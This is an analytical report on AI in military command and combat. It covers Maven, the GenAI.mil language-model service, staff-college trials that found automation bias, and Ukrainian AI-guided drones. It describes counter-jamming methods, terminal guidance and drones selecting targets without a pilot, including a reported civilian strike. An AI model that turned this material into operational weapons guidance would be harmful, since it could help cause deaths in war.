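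Pfaff also treats forecasts and plans as much the same problem, although forecasts are easier to score. A forecast that an enemy will attack by Friday proves right or wrong. One result shows little, but if a system has given a 70% chance to each of 100 such events, about 70 should happen. Plans can't be tested this way, because nobody sees what the rejected plan would have achieved. So a track record can support some trust in predictions of enemy behaviour, at least until the enemy changes methods.

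Adaptive fit is the hardest to measure in advance, because it depends on an opponent who is also adapting. Pfaff accepts that a full assessment is possible only after a decision has been carried out, but he replies that a commander needs only a good-enough fit, meaning one better than any competitor's. Before a war, however, the commander doesn't know how good the competitor's fit is.

Pfaff's criticism of reliability partly applies to the proposal itself. An F1 score is a measure of reliability. Pfaff also wants staffs to rescore every measure in each cycle and watch the trend, which would give them a record of past fit. They would rely on that record as they do on a classifier's, and it could mislead them for the same reason if the next war were different.

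One of Pfaff's standards, "cognitive resonance", could even make matters worse. The term, which he takes from the researchers Putnoki and Orosz, means the degree to which a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. Software could therefore score well by recommending what a commander already favors. In Pfaff's own historical example, General Ulysses Grant left his supply lines behind to attack Vicksburg in 1863. His plan broke accepted principles, and General William Sherman did not see its promise, but it succeeded. If software had recommended the plan to Sherman, it would presumably have scored poorly for resonance.

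Fit is more useful as a list of questions for testers than as a replacement for reliability. A classifier's accuracy does not measure whether the staff can see how uncertain the classifier is, or whether they will drop an explanation when the evidence contradicts it. Failures on these two points mattered most on the *Vincennes* and in the Patriot batteries. But Pfaff does not report scores for the corps or any other unit, so it is unclear whether two sets of assessors would rate the same headquarters alike.

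### Maven's growth and the Ivy Sting exercises

The Army is now building a broader system, Next Generation Command and Control, and testing it in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. Pfaff reports that the series has grown from one firing system linked to one command node to three systems linked to six nodes. Later exercises will add sensors, logistics and casualty evacuation. Scarlet Dragon also began with a single task and expanded gradually. Kurilla judged his team by how well the corps handled targets, but the number of linked nodes describes only the platform. These figures don't show whether soldiers in Ivy Sting found targets faster, caught more of the software's mistakes, or could switch off an algorithm they distrusted.

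Maven has spread far beyond the corps. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In some cases even platoons use systems such as Maven, according to DefenseScoop. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. That should help companies like those that worked on the early versions at a loss. However, engineers cannot sit beside each of 80,000 users, so a platoon that sees an algorithm failing in the snow may have nobody to report it to.

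The corps still runs its own exercise, Scarlet Dragon, now three times a year. In a recent exercise, an artillery brigade practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while receiving target data through Maven.

CSET's 2026 report urges other commands to copy the corps's pairing of operators with software engineers, and asks the Pentagon to send those commands specialist support teams. It identifies access to data as the main obstacle in the two other uses of AI it studied, ammunition supply and the planning of daily air missions. Individual units keep much of the necessary information in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets that only they use. Lessons from exercises are not shared well either. CSIS cites an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that the Pentagon's effort to connect its command systems suffered from "limited awareness of experimentation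 lessons learned".

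## Language models in headquarters staff work

Maven handles images and targets, but most of what a headquarters produces is text. Its planners read an order from a higher headquarters, along with intelligence summaries, legal annexes and supply notes, and then write their own order. Language models, which generate text in reply to written instructions, can do much of this quickly, and the Pentagon has given its whole workforce access to several. In trials at American staff colleges, models saved a lot of time and once exposed an assumption the staff didn't know it was making. In another game, a model's flawed plan misled a team, and one officer still defended the plan after the flaw was known. Some writers on command are more worried that the next generation of officers may never learn to plan without the software.

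### What the models do for a staff

US Army staffs plan in a set sequence, the Military Decision-Making Process. In its second step, mission analysis, they work out what the higher headquarters wants, what the enemy is doing, and what forces and time they have. They then develop courses of action, wargame and compare them, and write the order. Planning can require a lot of reading. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning by language models, presents each invented crisis in ten to twelve documents with up to 243,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words. The documents describe the situation, as a real staff's papers would, but leave "key judgments implicit".

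The simplest use of a model is to summarize such a packet in a page. From the Green Notebook's *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025), a guide for staff officers, also recommends asking for a first problem statement, an outline of the mission-analysis brief and criteria for comparing courses of action. A model can also turn rough ideas into slides or a written order. Students at the Army's Command and General Staff College have used models to list facts, assumptions and risks, and to work out the enemy's reactions in wargames.

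In the Air Force's trials of tactical plan generators, judges could count how many plans would work. Staff writing is harder to score, because a problem statement can be clear and follow doctrine but still address the wrong problem.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched its AI service, GenAI.mil, on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) promised access for all military personnel, civilians and contractors in its launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Some employees suspected the pop-up invitation was a cybersecurity test, according to Lopez (2025) in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*. Posters and an email from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, reassured them. Hegseth told staff to use AI every day and wrote that "it should be your teammate". At the end of August 2026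 the Pentagon added versions of Grok and ChatGPT. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that this lets users get "a first, second and third opinion".

The official user figures have risen quickly. GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and CDAO (2026) reported 1.6 million in June. On 31 August the Department of War put the total at over 1.7 million of its more than three million personnel. In September a senior official cited more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That weekly figure is higher than the all-time total reported about three weeks earlier. Use may have jumped when the new models arrived, or officials may have counted differently.

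These totals don't measure how much work people hand over. In the first six months users sent tens of millions of prompts, or between 12 and 60 each. Many users have probably done little more than try it, although users had also set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents by then.

The service accepts sensitive but unclassified material, so an officer can use it to draft a training order but not a real war plan, which is normally classified. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) mentions plans for versions on networks with a higher classification. It also barred personal data, but a later notice, *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, allows 36 categories of it.

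Under the same Marine rules, users must verify any output before using it officially, and they are accountable for the result. Training is free across the department. The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires every Marine to take an online course once, by 31 December 2026. The course lasts about 45 minutes and stresses "awareness rather than technical expertise". Its stated goal is for Marines to want to keep experimenting with AI, while mindful of the risks, so that they work faster. This may be enough to get people started, but it barely prepares them to find a subtle mistake in a 40,000-word problem. More advanced courses are due in the 2027 fiscal year.

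### Trials at the staff colleges

The biggest reported time saving comes from a trial of mission analysis at the Command and General Staff College, described in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026, Small Wars Journal). Fourteen students worked in the usual way, with minimal help from AI, while two others built AI agents on a Palantir platform. One agent had the whole scenario and Army doctrine, another had only the documents relevant to intelligence, and a third combined their output as an executive officer would. The fourteen students took about five hours, and the other two took two hours, including an hour to set up the agents. Weist and Kepley count this as a saving of three hours, but the larger group used about 70 person-hours of labour and the pair used four.

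Weist and Kepley rate the AI team's brief as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that needed maps and diagrams, which the agents could describe but not draw. The rating is hard to interpret because full marks meant an exact match with the fourteen students' work. Under that standard, a better mission statement than the students' would have lost marks, and Weist and Kepley thought the AI's was better. They also don't name the graders or explain the scoring. The Pentagon used a fairer method in GIDE 9, a headquarters experiment with AI for logistics. According to Breaking Defense, the assessors did not know which staff had used the software.

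The AI team's brief also lacked a risk assessment, because the agents' instructions omitted it. The trial did not test what the officers had learned. A staff does mission analysis partly so that its members know the problem well enough to cope when the plan fails. Fourteen people who have argued about it for five hours may know it better than two who have read an agent's slides. The organisers could have tested this by questioning both teams afterwards without letting them use their notes.

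Another trial at the college used a model to umpire a wargame. Weist, Kepley and Musgrove (2026), in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, describe a turn in which a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model ruled that the battalion would keep 75% of its strength and the enemy only 40%. The staff found this too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model had counted the full effect of the supporting aircraft and artillery, while the planners had unconsciously assumed that this effect would be marginal. They reran the turn with weaker support.

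| Close air support | Artillery | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The reruns proved that the verdict depended on fire support and moved in a sensible direction. Weist and colleagues make the broader claim that this proved the model's logic was sound, but the reruns cannot show whether a real battalion would keep 75% of its strength or 55%. Finding the hidden assumption was valuable either way, because the staff could now argue about it.

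The trial's other main finding was that prompts listing every friendly action in detail consistently produced results that favoured the officers' own side, while a shorter prompt produced results that seemed more realistic. But the staff judged realism by instinct, and the turn with the battalion had shown that their instinct could be wrong.

Two games at the Army War College in July 2025 went less well. Wilcox and Metcalf, who describe them in *AI Command and Staff* (2026), watched a team of staff officers ask Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o, for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, but one member still objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game.

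In the other game, student strategists proposed an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by design, reason its way to an unprecedented idea. The example doesn't support this conclusion very well, because Taiwan is not an unprecedented idea. A model's training data will include countless documents about China that mention it, and the students missed it too. It seems more likely that nothing in the scenario or the prompts pointed towards Taiwan. The practical lesson is that a model can overlook the same things as the group using it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

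The Marine Corps has studied when officers choose to use a language model. A few students at its Command and Staff College had access to one during four exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, analyzed surveys and usage records but did not grade the plans. Students used the model most in mission analysis and outside their own specialties. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when assigned a job such as supply planning. This is a sensible way to learn the basics, but it means people use the model most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. In the final exercise, where more students worked in their own field, they often found its answers redundant and tended to ask each other instead.

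The models in the Army trials were well behind the best available by late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to how often a current model would be wrong. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that four commercial systems passed the college's oral examination before faculty panels in early 2026. People's habit of deferring to a fluent draft may have changed less than the models have.

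### Rival explanations and a shared first draft

A hypothetical example shows how the same model can both help and mislead a staff. A division is defending a river. Overnight it receives reports that enemy bridging trucks are near the northern crossing, that two enemy brigades have gone silent on the radio, and that fuel convoys are driving south. The intelligence officer expects an attack at the northern crossing within two days. Before she writes this down, she asks a model for other explanations that fit the reports and for evidence that would distinguish between them.

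| Explanation | What it leaves unexplained | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | Fuel going south | Artillery moving up behind the northern site |
| Feint in the north, attack in the south | Nothing so far | More bridging equipment hidden near the southern site |
| Fresh units replacing tired ones | The bridging trucks | Empty trucks and ambulances heading to the rear |

In data-frame terms, she has questioned her frame before an anomaly forced her to. The scenario about the Afghan governor showed that experience alone does not guarantee this. The language model produces its list in a minute, and she doesn't have to believe any of it for it to be useful, because the last column shows her where to send a drone.

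Suppose an intelligence officer is short of time and asks a language model to write the morning intelligence summary. The model produces a clear paragraph about an attack in the north. The operations, logistics, engineer and artillery sections paste that paragraph into the same model, and each gets back a well-organised estimate that assumes a northern attack. At the briefing, the commander hears five sections agree and thinks they reached five separate judgments, but all five relied on the model's original paragraph.

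The commander gains as well as loses from using the model. Suppose each of five officers, working alone, would misread the enemy 30% of the time, independently of the others, while the model's draft is wrong only 10% of the time. Suppose also that officers who start from the draft correct a wrong one one time in five and never introduce errors into a correct one. Each officer would then be wrong 8% of the time.

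| | Working separately | Starting from one draft |
|---|---|---|
| A given officer is wrong | 30% | 8% |
| At least three of the five are wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All five are wrong | 0.2% | 3.3% |

Each officer is more likely to be right with the AI draft, and so is a majority vote. But the chance that no officer has the right explanation rises from about one in 400 to one in 30, and in those cases the commander gets no warning. Real officers went to the same schools and talk to each other, so one in 400 is certainly too low for a staff without AI, and the true difference is smaller.

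Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this uniformity "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it makes surprise and deception harder to recognise. GenAI.mil's three suppliers offer some protection, especially since Boyce and colleagues found meaningful differences between models, but less if all three models start from the same summary. An enemy with access to similar commercial models could also ask them what an American staff would probably conclude.

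### Whether reliance erodes command judgment

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are most concerned with *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. Officers develop this intuition through practice. If AI does the work that used to provide that practice, future commanders will have less of this intuition. They will therefore be worse at noticing when the AI is wrong, and may then rely on it even more.

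Intuition seems to come from practice, at least in some jobs, such as firefighting. But the fire commanders Klein studied saw within minutes whether a fire was going out, whereas an officer who drafts a supply estimate for an exercise may never find out if it was right. Reformatting somebody else's annex probably teaches her nothing about the enemy. Nobody has measured how much of a commander's judgment comes from staff work, and the amount must depend on the task.

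Whether AI deprives officers of practice depends on how a staff uses the time it saves. In the mission-analysis trial, two officers replaced fourteen. The other twelve would have missed practice if they had spent the afternoon on administration, but would have gained some if they had used it to plan against a second and third enemy. Weist and Kepley expect AI to free officers from rote synthesis for harder thinking, but they give no evidence for this. Rote synthesis may also be how a young captain learns what an ordinary report looks like.

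The best-known sign that skill can fade comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths in the bowel, and doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

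A drop of that size in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study had no comparison centres without the software. The total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors might have been paying less attention when it was off, and inattention would be easier to correct than a loss of skill.

The comparison with command is loose in any case. Looking for growths on a screen is more like spotting tanks in satellite images than guessing what an enemy general will do. The argument about future commanders is also mostly about people who would never acquire the skill, and the study provides no evidence about them because its doctors already had it.

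The last step assumes that checking a plan takes the same skill as making one. Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests that checking can take more. Confirming that a unit in the order exists requires only patience, but fact-checking won't reveal that a well-written plan addresses the wrong problem. Noticing that takes judgment. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted wrong recommendations 60% to 80% of the time. That is far above the rate among the West Point cadets, so the danger varies with the setting.

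Direct evidence will come too late to be very useful. An officer commissioned in 2026 will probably not command a brigade until the 2040s. By then the software may seldom need correcting in ordinary conditions, but she would still need her own judgment when the enemy jams the network or feeds it false reports.

Simulation could give officers more practice than they have ever had. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests using it to give future commanders experience of headquarters work. With a language model playing the enemy, a captain could fight for the same river ten times in a week and see the outcome each time, getting the quick feedback that staff work usually lacks. But she would be learning from the model's version of war, which may be biased. The wargame umpire at the staff college kept favouring friendly forces when it had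 detailed prompts, and officers who trained with it for years might become confidently over-optimistic. Armies would have to keep comparing the simulator with live exercises and real battles.

### Habits and structures that could protect judgment

The easiest remedy is for officers to write down their own view before they see the model's. This gives them practice, and it gives the commander at the river five separate judgments to start from. It also leaves a record of whether the model's output changed people's minds for the better. Telling people to wait may not be enough. The War College's organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, and the flawed plan still anchored the team. If each member had already written a plan, they could have compared the flawed one with their own. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed checkpoints at which planners compare their analysis with the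 model's, which is compatible with this remedy as long as the planners do their own analysis first.

A commander can also appoint someone to argue against the agreed view. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want this to be routine, and Weist and colleagues suggest giving the job to a model, which has no stake in the staff's plan. A model will produce objections on demand, without the career risk a person might face. But people easily discount objections from someone whose job is to object. If the challenger relies on the same model and summary as everyone else, the challenger and the staff may both overlook the southern crossing.

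The staff gets less done in exercises with the system switched off, but no other remedy here would show whether skill is fading. A headquarters could do one mission analysis a year without the system and have outsiders grade it without knowing which year it came from.

Marine Corps University's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides for something similar in the classroom, but as an exception. AI is allowed by default, though instructors can restrict it in examinations. To ban it from an assignment, they must explain in writing which skill the ban is meant to build, such as solving problems where the technology is unavailable or compromised. This requirement protects students from bans based only on an instructor's dislike of AI, but it also makes unaided practice depend on instructors finding the time to justify it.

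Balis and O'Neill would change how the headquarters is organised, because they think adding AI to the present structure only digitises it. They expect headquarters to become smaller and flatter, and they question the numbered branches that separate intelligence, operations, logistics and plans. They see the least reason to separate plans from current operations, because faster decisions would erase that boundary. Britain's Standing Joint Force Headquarters had already tried organising itself around four functions (understand, design, operate and enable) before returning to the branches. In a 2021 exercise with AI decision-support tools, the branches proved a poor fit and the headquarters had to adapt partway through.

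The paper predates ChatGPT and rests on published research and interviews. Its most striking claim, that a British brigade did parts of its planning ten times faster, comes from an interview with one brigadier. Balis and O'Neill largely present their proposals as things to try in exercises, and they are better read that way.

Their ideas about careers follow from a different view of the commander, as someone who frames the problem for a mixed team of soldiers, civilians and software. They would place officers in companies that use advanced AI and bring civilians into defence at senior levels. They also want smaller headquarters to keep posts in which future commanders can gain experience. This conflicts with the reason for shrinking a headquarters, because replacing fourteen planners with two saves money by removing the jobs in which captains learn to plan.

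Balis and O'Neill give a military reason for keeping more staff than the technology requires. An enemy will try to destroy or corrupt a headquarters' systems, so the headquarters needs people who can keep working without AI. These staff would have to practise planning by hand, and an army could fill the posts with the captains and majors it expects to command brigades in twenty years.

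## Ukrainian drone crews and developers learning from each other

A Ukrainian drone crew usually knows within minutes whether a mission succeeded, because its drone hits, misses or disappears from the screen, whereas a staff officer may wait years to find out whether a plan was any good. Crews pass on what they learn to developers, who can sometimes change a drone within days. Those changes have taken much longer to reach the rest of the army, and the channels for sharing lessons capture some kinds of evidence better than others.

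### From a jammed link to a changed drone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually carrying explosives, that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. The pilot's commands and the video normally travel by radio, so a jammer can cut the link by flooding the drone's frequencies with noise. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian team for six months from late 2024, found FPV drones highly vulnerable to jamming and was "a bit disillusioned" by the end.

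Published accounts tend to describe only part of how a crew's complaint leads to a solution, but together they show roughly how the process works. The crew contacts the manufacturer. In *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop*, Buchatskiy and Honcharuk (2026) give the example of a platoon commander whose ground robot fails near Kupyansk. The commander can send the manufacturer a 15-second video on the messaging app Signal and, "in ideal conditions", get a software patch or a modified part within days. Some companies send engineers to the unit to find the fault.

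If the cause is jamming, the developer can strengthen the link, replace it or make the drone need it less. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes all three. In 2022 Ukrainians added signal amplifiers and remote antennas to counter truck-mounted jammers. During 2023 jammers shrank to between 1 and 30 kilograms, and listening equipment identified which frequencies to jam. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but makes them heavier and slower. Others carry a small computer with its own camera that takes over for the last few hundred metres, a technique called terminal guidance or "last-mile targeting".

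Reporters for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a field test by the Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that tests its guided drones every day. A pilot flew towards an old car on a dirt road, selected it on his monitor and waited for a red flash showing that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The test was fairly gentle, since a company employee was driving the car.

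A software fix can reach every drone of the same model over the air, but new hardware takes longer. Frontline units run their own workshops, and Buchatskiy and Honcharuk describe how the 3rd Assault Brigade's laboratory developed a long-range drone that a company later mass-produced. But engineers have to tune each guidance computer to one type of airframe, and crews can't move it to another type in the field, so a solution for one brigade's drones may be useless to a neighboring brigade.

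Other reported times for a change are also short. Popovych, an interviewee in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Ukraine Building Drone Industry Under Fire*, says it takes weeks to go from identifying a need to testing a product in combat. In mid-2022, new Russian camouflage and decoys confused the drones' recognition software. Soldiers and volunteer programmers retrained it on new images and issued a patch within days, according to *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, a study by West, Keene and colleagues published by the Australian Army. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk describe slower firms, mostly ones that sell to Western governments, which lock their production batches for months and test on their own ranges with their own pilots.

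Nobody appears to have published an average response time, or a count of the reports that manufacturers ignored, so "within days" is best read as what a well-connected crew can hope for. Producing a new design in quantity can take much longer, as fibre-optic drones show. Ukrainians began experimenting with them in 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity. Russia saw the idea and expanded its own production from November 2024.

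### Delta, direct contact and Brave1

Delta is the Ukrainian forces' shared battlefield map, which soldiers can follow in real time on a phone or tablet. *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие* (Легалов and Барышников, 2026) reports that the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told senators in May 2026 that Delta joined every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network. A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps, quoted in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, said that artillery used to take at least 20 minutes to fire after a unit reported an enemy position, and now takes three to five.

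That is the time to hit a target, however, not the time to learn something. Delta shows a new crew where the enemy is and what others have seen, but a symbol on the map does not explain why yesterday's drone lost its link. A shared map also spreads mistakes quickly, as the large screen did on the *Vincennes*.

Direct contact with manufacturers supplies the missing explanation only to the people in the conversation. The Royal Australian Air Force notes that personal relationships help crews get replacement parts sooner. A crew without an engineer's phone number may therefore wait longer. Manufacturers will hear most from units that already know their products well, and may conclude that the products are easier to use than they are.

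Brave1 is a Ukrainian state agency that serves as the entry point for more than 2,000 start-ups and smaller companies. It gives grants, finds investors and helps firms get onto official purchasing lists. It also runs an online market where units order their own equipment, including drones, ground robots and jammers. Orders show developers what crews want, though a crew can want something because a neighbouring unit has it or because the marketing is good.

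### What the points scheme rewards

Units can exchange points for some of this equipment. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, or e-points, a unit submits its tally of strikes to Delta with video evidence and receives points for those that officials verify (Shevko, 2025). Brave1's director told Janes that a casualty earns 12 points, an immobilised tank 20 and a destroyed tank 40. The number of participating units rose from 95 in August 2025 to 400 that autumn, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister in charge (cited in DroneXL, 2025). Fedorov later said that 95% of drone units had joined by 2026 and that the scheme had delivered more than 181,000 items that year (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*, 2026).

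The scheme gives commanders a large, checked record of which units and weapons get results. It also favours results that a camera can confirm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an entry made up of two videos. One cuts out as a drone reaches a soldier, and the other, from a surveillance drone, shows the body. A crew without a second drone overhead may struggle to prove the same result.

This can change which target a crew prefers. In the following example the point values are real and the percentages are invented.

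| | Soldier near the front | Tank further back |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a success | 12 | 40 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 25% |
| Expected points if every success counted | 6 | 10 |
| Chance of filming the result | 90% | 40% |
| Expected points with video proof | 5.4 | 4 |

The tank is the better target by the scheme's values, but the need for proof makes the soldier worth more to the crew. Preventive work earns even less credit, because a crew whose patrols keep Russian trucks off a road for a week has nothing to film.

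Officials have adjusted the scheme several times. The analyst Stepanenko, quoted in *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), said soldiers could at first easily concentrate on "things that are really in front of you", but now have reason to go after trucks more than 100 kilometres away. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has also added points for reconnaissance, snipers and mobile air-defence teams. But a unit still has to score well to get the equipment that would help it score better, so one in a quiet sector or with poor drones can fall behind for reasons unrelated to its skill.

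### Combat video as training data

Drone footage also trains the software that recognises targets. Resilience Media reports an estimate that Ukraine had gathered about two million hours of battlefield video by late 2024. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that more than 100 companies use the Dataroom, a shared collection that covers different weather, times of day and sensors. Allies want the data too, and Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 that will give it access to another Ukrainian database, Avengers Labs.

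This channel has the widest reach, because a crew's footage can improve software used by people the crew will never meet. But Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that the footage comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras. Models trained on it can distinguish a tank from a person, she said, but nobody has worked out how to distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. When jamming cuts a drone's video link, the recording on the ground stops too, so the library probably has the least footage of the seconds when terminal guidance has to work without the pilot. Recording on board would not help much, because a drone that explodes would usually destroy its own recording.

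### What crews get from AI guidance

Pilots who have spoken publicly about terminal guidance tend to like it. One with the call sign Mex, quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, said that without it he would probably not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. A speaker quoted in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив»* praises target recognition because the software can spot a target from a kilometre away that "you may not even see". This is useful but calls for care, because pilots can't check the software's label on a target they can't see.

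The reported success rates all point upwards but disagree about the starting point.

- Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with the company's products. He called the results preliminary.
- Kirichenko (2025) gives a rise from between 30% and 50% to around 80%.
- Breaking Defense (2025) relays an estimate from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that AI makes a hit three or four times as likely.

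The first figure comes from the manufacturer. The other two come from outsiders, but a fourfold improvement is much larger than a rise from 50% to 80%. To measure the improvement reliably, crews would have to fly drones with and without guidance against similar targets under similar jamming, and no such trial appears to be public.

Crews may not need to know the exact hit rate to decide whether to buy The Fourth Law's module, which costs about $70. If a $500 drone hits 20% of the time without the module, each hit costs $2,500. With the module, each hit costs less if the hit rate rises above 23%. The module can therefore be a sensible purchase even if the claimed 80% hit rate is badly exaggerated, so its popularity is weak evidence for that figure.

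A pilot who relies on the guidance also gives up the chance to reconsider. The Fourth Law's drone takes over for the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. If jamming has cut the link and a civilian car then pulls up beside the target, the pilot cannot call the drone back, and it acts on the video frame from the moment she locked on.

### How far autonomy had spread by late 2026

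Kostiuk and colleagues point out that Ukrainians call almost any drone with some automatic function "AI" or "autonomous". The simplest systems only follow a patch of contrast on the screen. Asking what the software does is therefore more useful than counting AI drones.

| Function | Reported use |
|---|---|
| Following a target the pilot has selected | Fairly standard on FPV drones |
| Navigating without satellite signals | In use on mid-range strike drones |
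| Coordinating several drones | Small groups, usually three to eight |
| Selecting a target without a pilot | Reported on both sides, scale unclear |

AI drones have spread quickly. In mid-2025 neither side was using them at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. That September, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks. By the spring of 2026, Axe writes, AI-guided mid-range drones were striking Russian supply convoys relentlessly.

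The largest reported use is of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. An unnamed defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Hornet can detect and engage targets by itself, but the source did not say how often a person had chosen the target first.

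On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Analysis of the debris indicated that this drone, too, had chosen its own target, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). By then, Bondar's warning about soldiers and civilians had become a practical concern.

### Uneven units and an enemy that learns

Ukraine's method depends on many small groups solving their own problems, which has drawbacks. Volunteers and home workshops equipped many early drone units. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, finds that this has produced a vast range of drone types, with inconsistent operating procedures and widely varying quality. A pilot who changes units may have to learn a new machine, and an update can cause difficulty even for one who stays. The variety has one advantage, because a jammer set against one unit's drones may not work against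 another's.

Learning is weaker at the central level. Kostiuk and colleagues describe Ukraine as an agile experimenter with AI that often lacks clear definitions or a central strategy, and report that its decentralised electronic warfare is hard to coordinate. Matlack and Gill (2026) note that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has said the experience of the best drone units "must be scaled across all the forces", which suggests that it had not been. Skill is also harder to copy than software, and one Ukrainian instructor told Kostiuk and colleagues that nobody can shorten the training cycle.

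How much this matters depends on how quickly Russia learns, and accounts conflict. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk argue that Ukraine can count on staying ahead because Russia adapts slowly. But CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes Russia improving its long-range Geran drones in a cycle of weeks, testing improvised changes in combat, dropping the failures, and standardising and mass-producing the rest. Perhaps Ukraine is quicker to invent and Russia quicker to standardise. The fibre-optic drones fit that reading, and they suggest that inventing something first does little for an army that can't make enough of it.

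### Australia's plan for changes between engagements

An army at peace can control versions and test carefully, but it doesn't learn from combat what needs fixing. West and colleagues write that Australian soldiers are "empowered to be adaptive, but not to adapt their equipment". In their study, they examine how such an army could let its units modify robots and AI between engagements, but they consider changes during a fight unrealistic with current technology.

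West and colleagues identify five gaps. The Australian forces have no team to modify autonomous systems in the field and no uniformed AI specialists. Units can't easily extract the data their machines collect. Software changes usually have to go through several stages of certification, and doctrine does not cover the subject. Ukrainian crews got around most of these problems with volunteers and messaging apps. West and colleagues admire the speed but warn that unchecked local fixes can leave units with incompatible versions.

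One proposed solution is a permanent support unit of technicians and programmers who could retrain a model, test it and send it to deployed machines within 24 to 72 hours. Commanders would approve limits on the changes in advance. Australia already has a similar unit, which updates aircraft with data on new electronic threats. Common interfaces would let technicians swap parts, as they did at a NATO exercise after jamming disabled a robotic vehicle unit's radios. They fitted an optical link and radios on other frequencies overnight.

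The target is ambitious, since even with engineers at its exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps changed Maven on a 90-day cycle. Testing is likely to be the hardest part. If the support unit retrains a model overnight and finds no errors in 300 test images, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 20 mistakes a day for a system that examines 2,000 objects a day. West and colleagues recall a trial in which US Marines got past an AI camera by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes. They assert that a retrained model would have caught the Marines the next day. That is possible, but the retrained model might also have raised a false alarm for every cardboard box.

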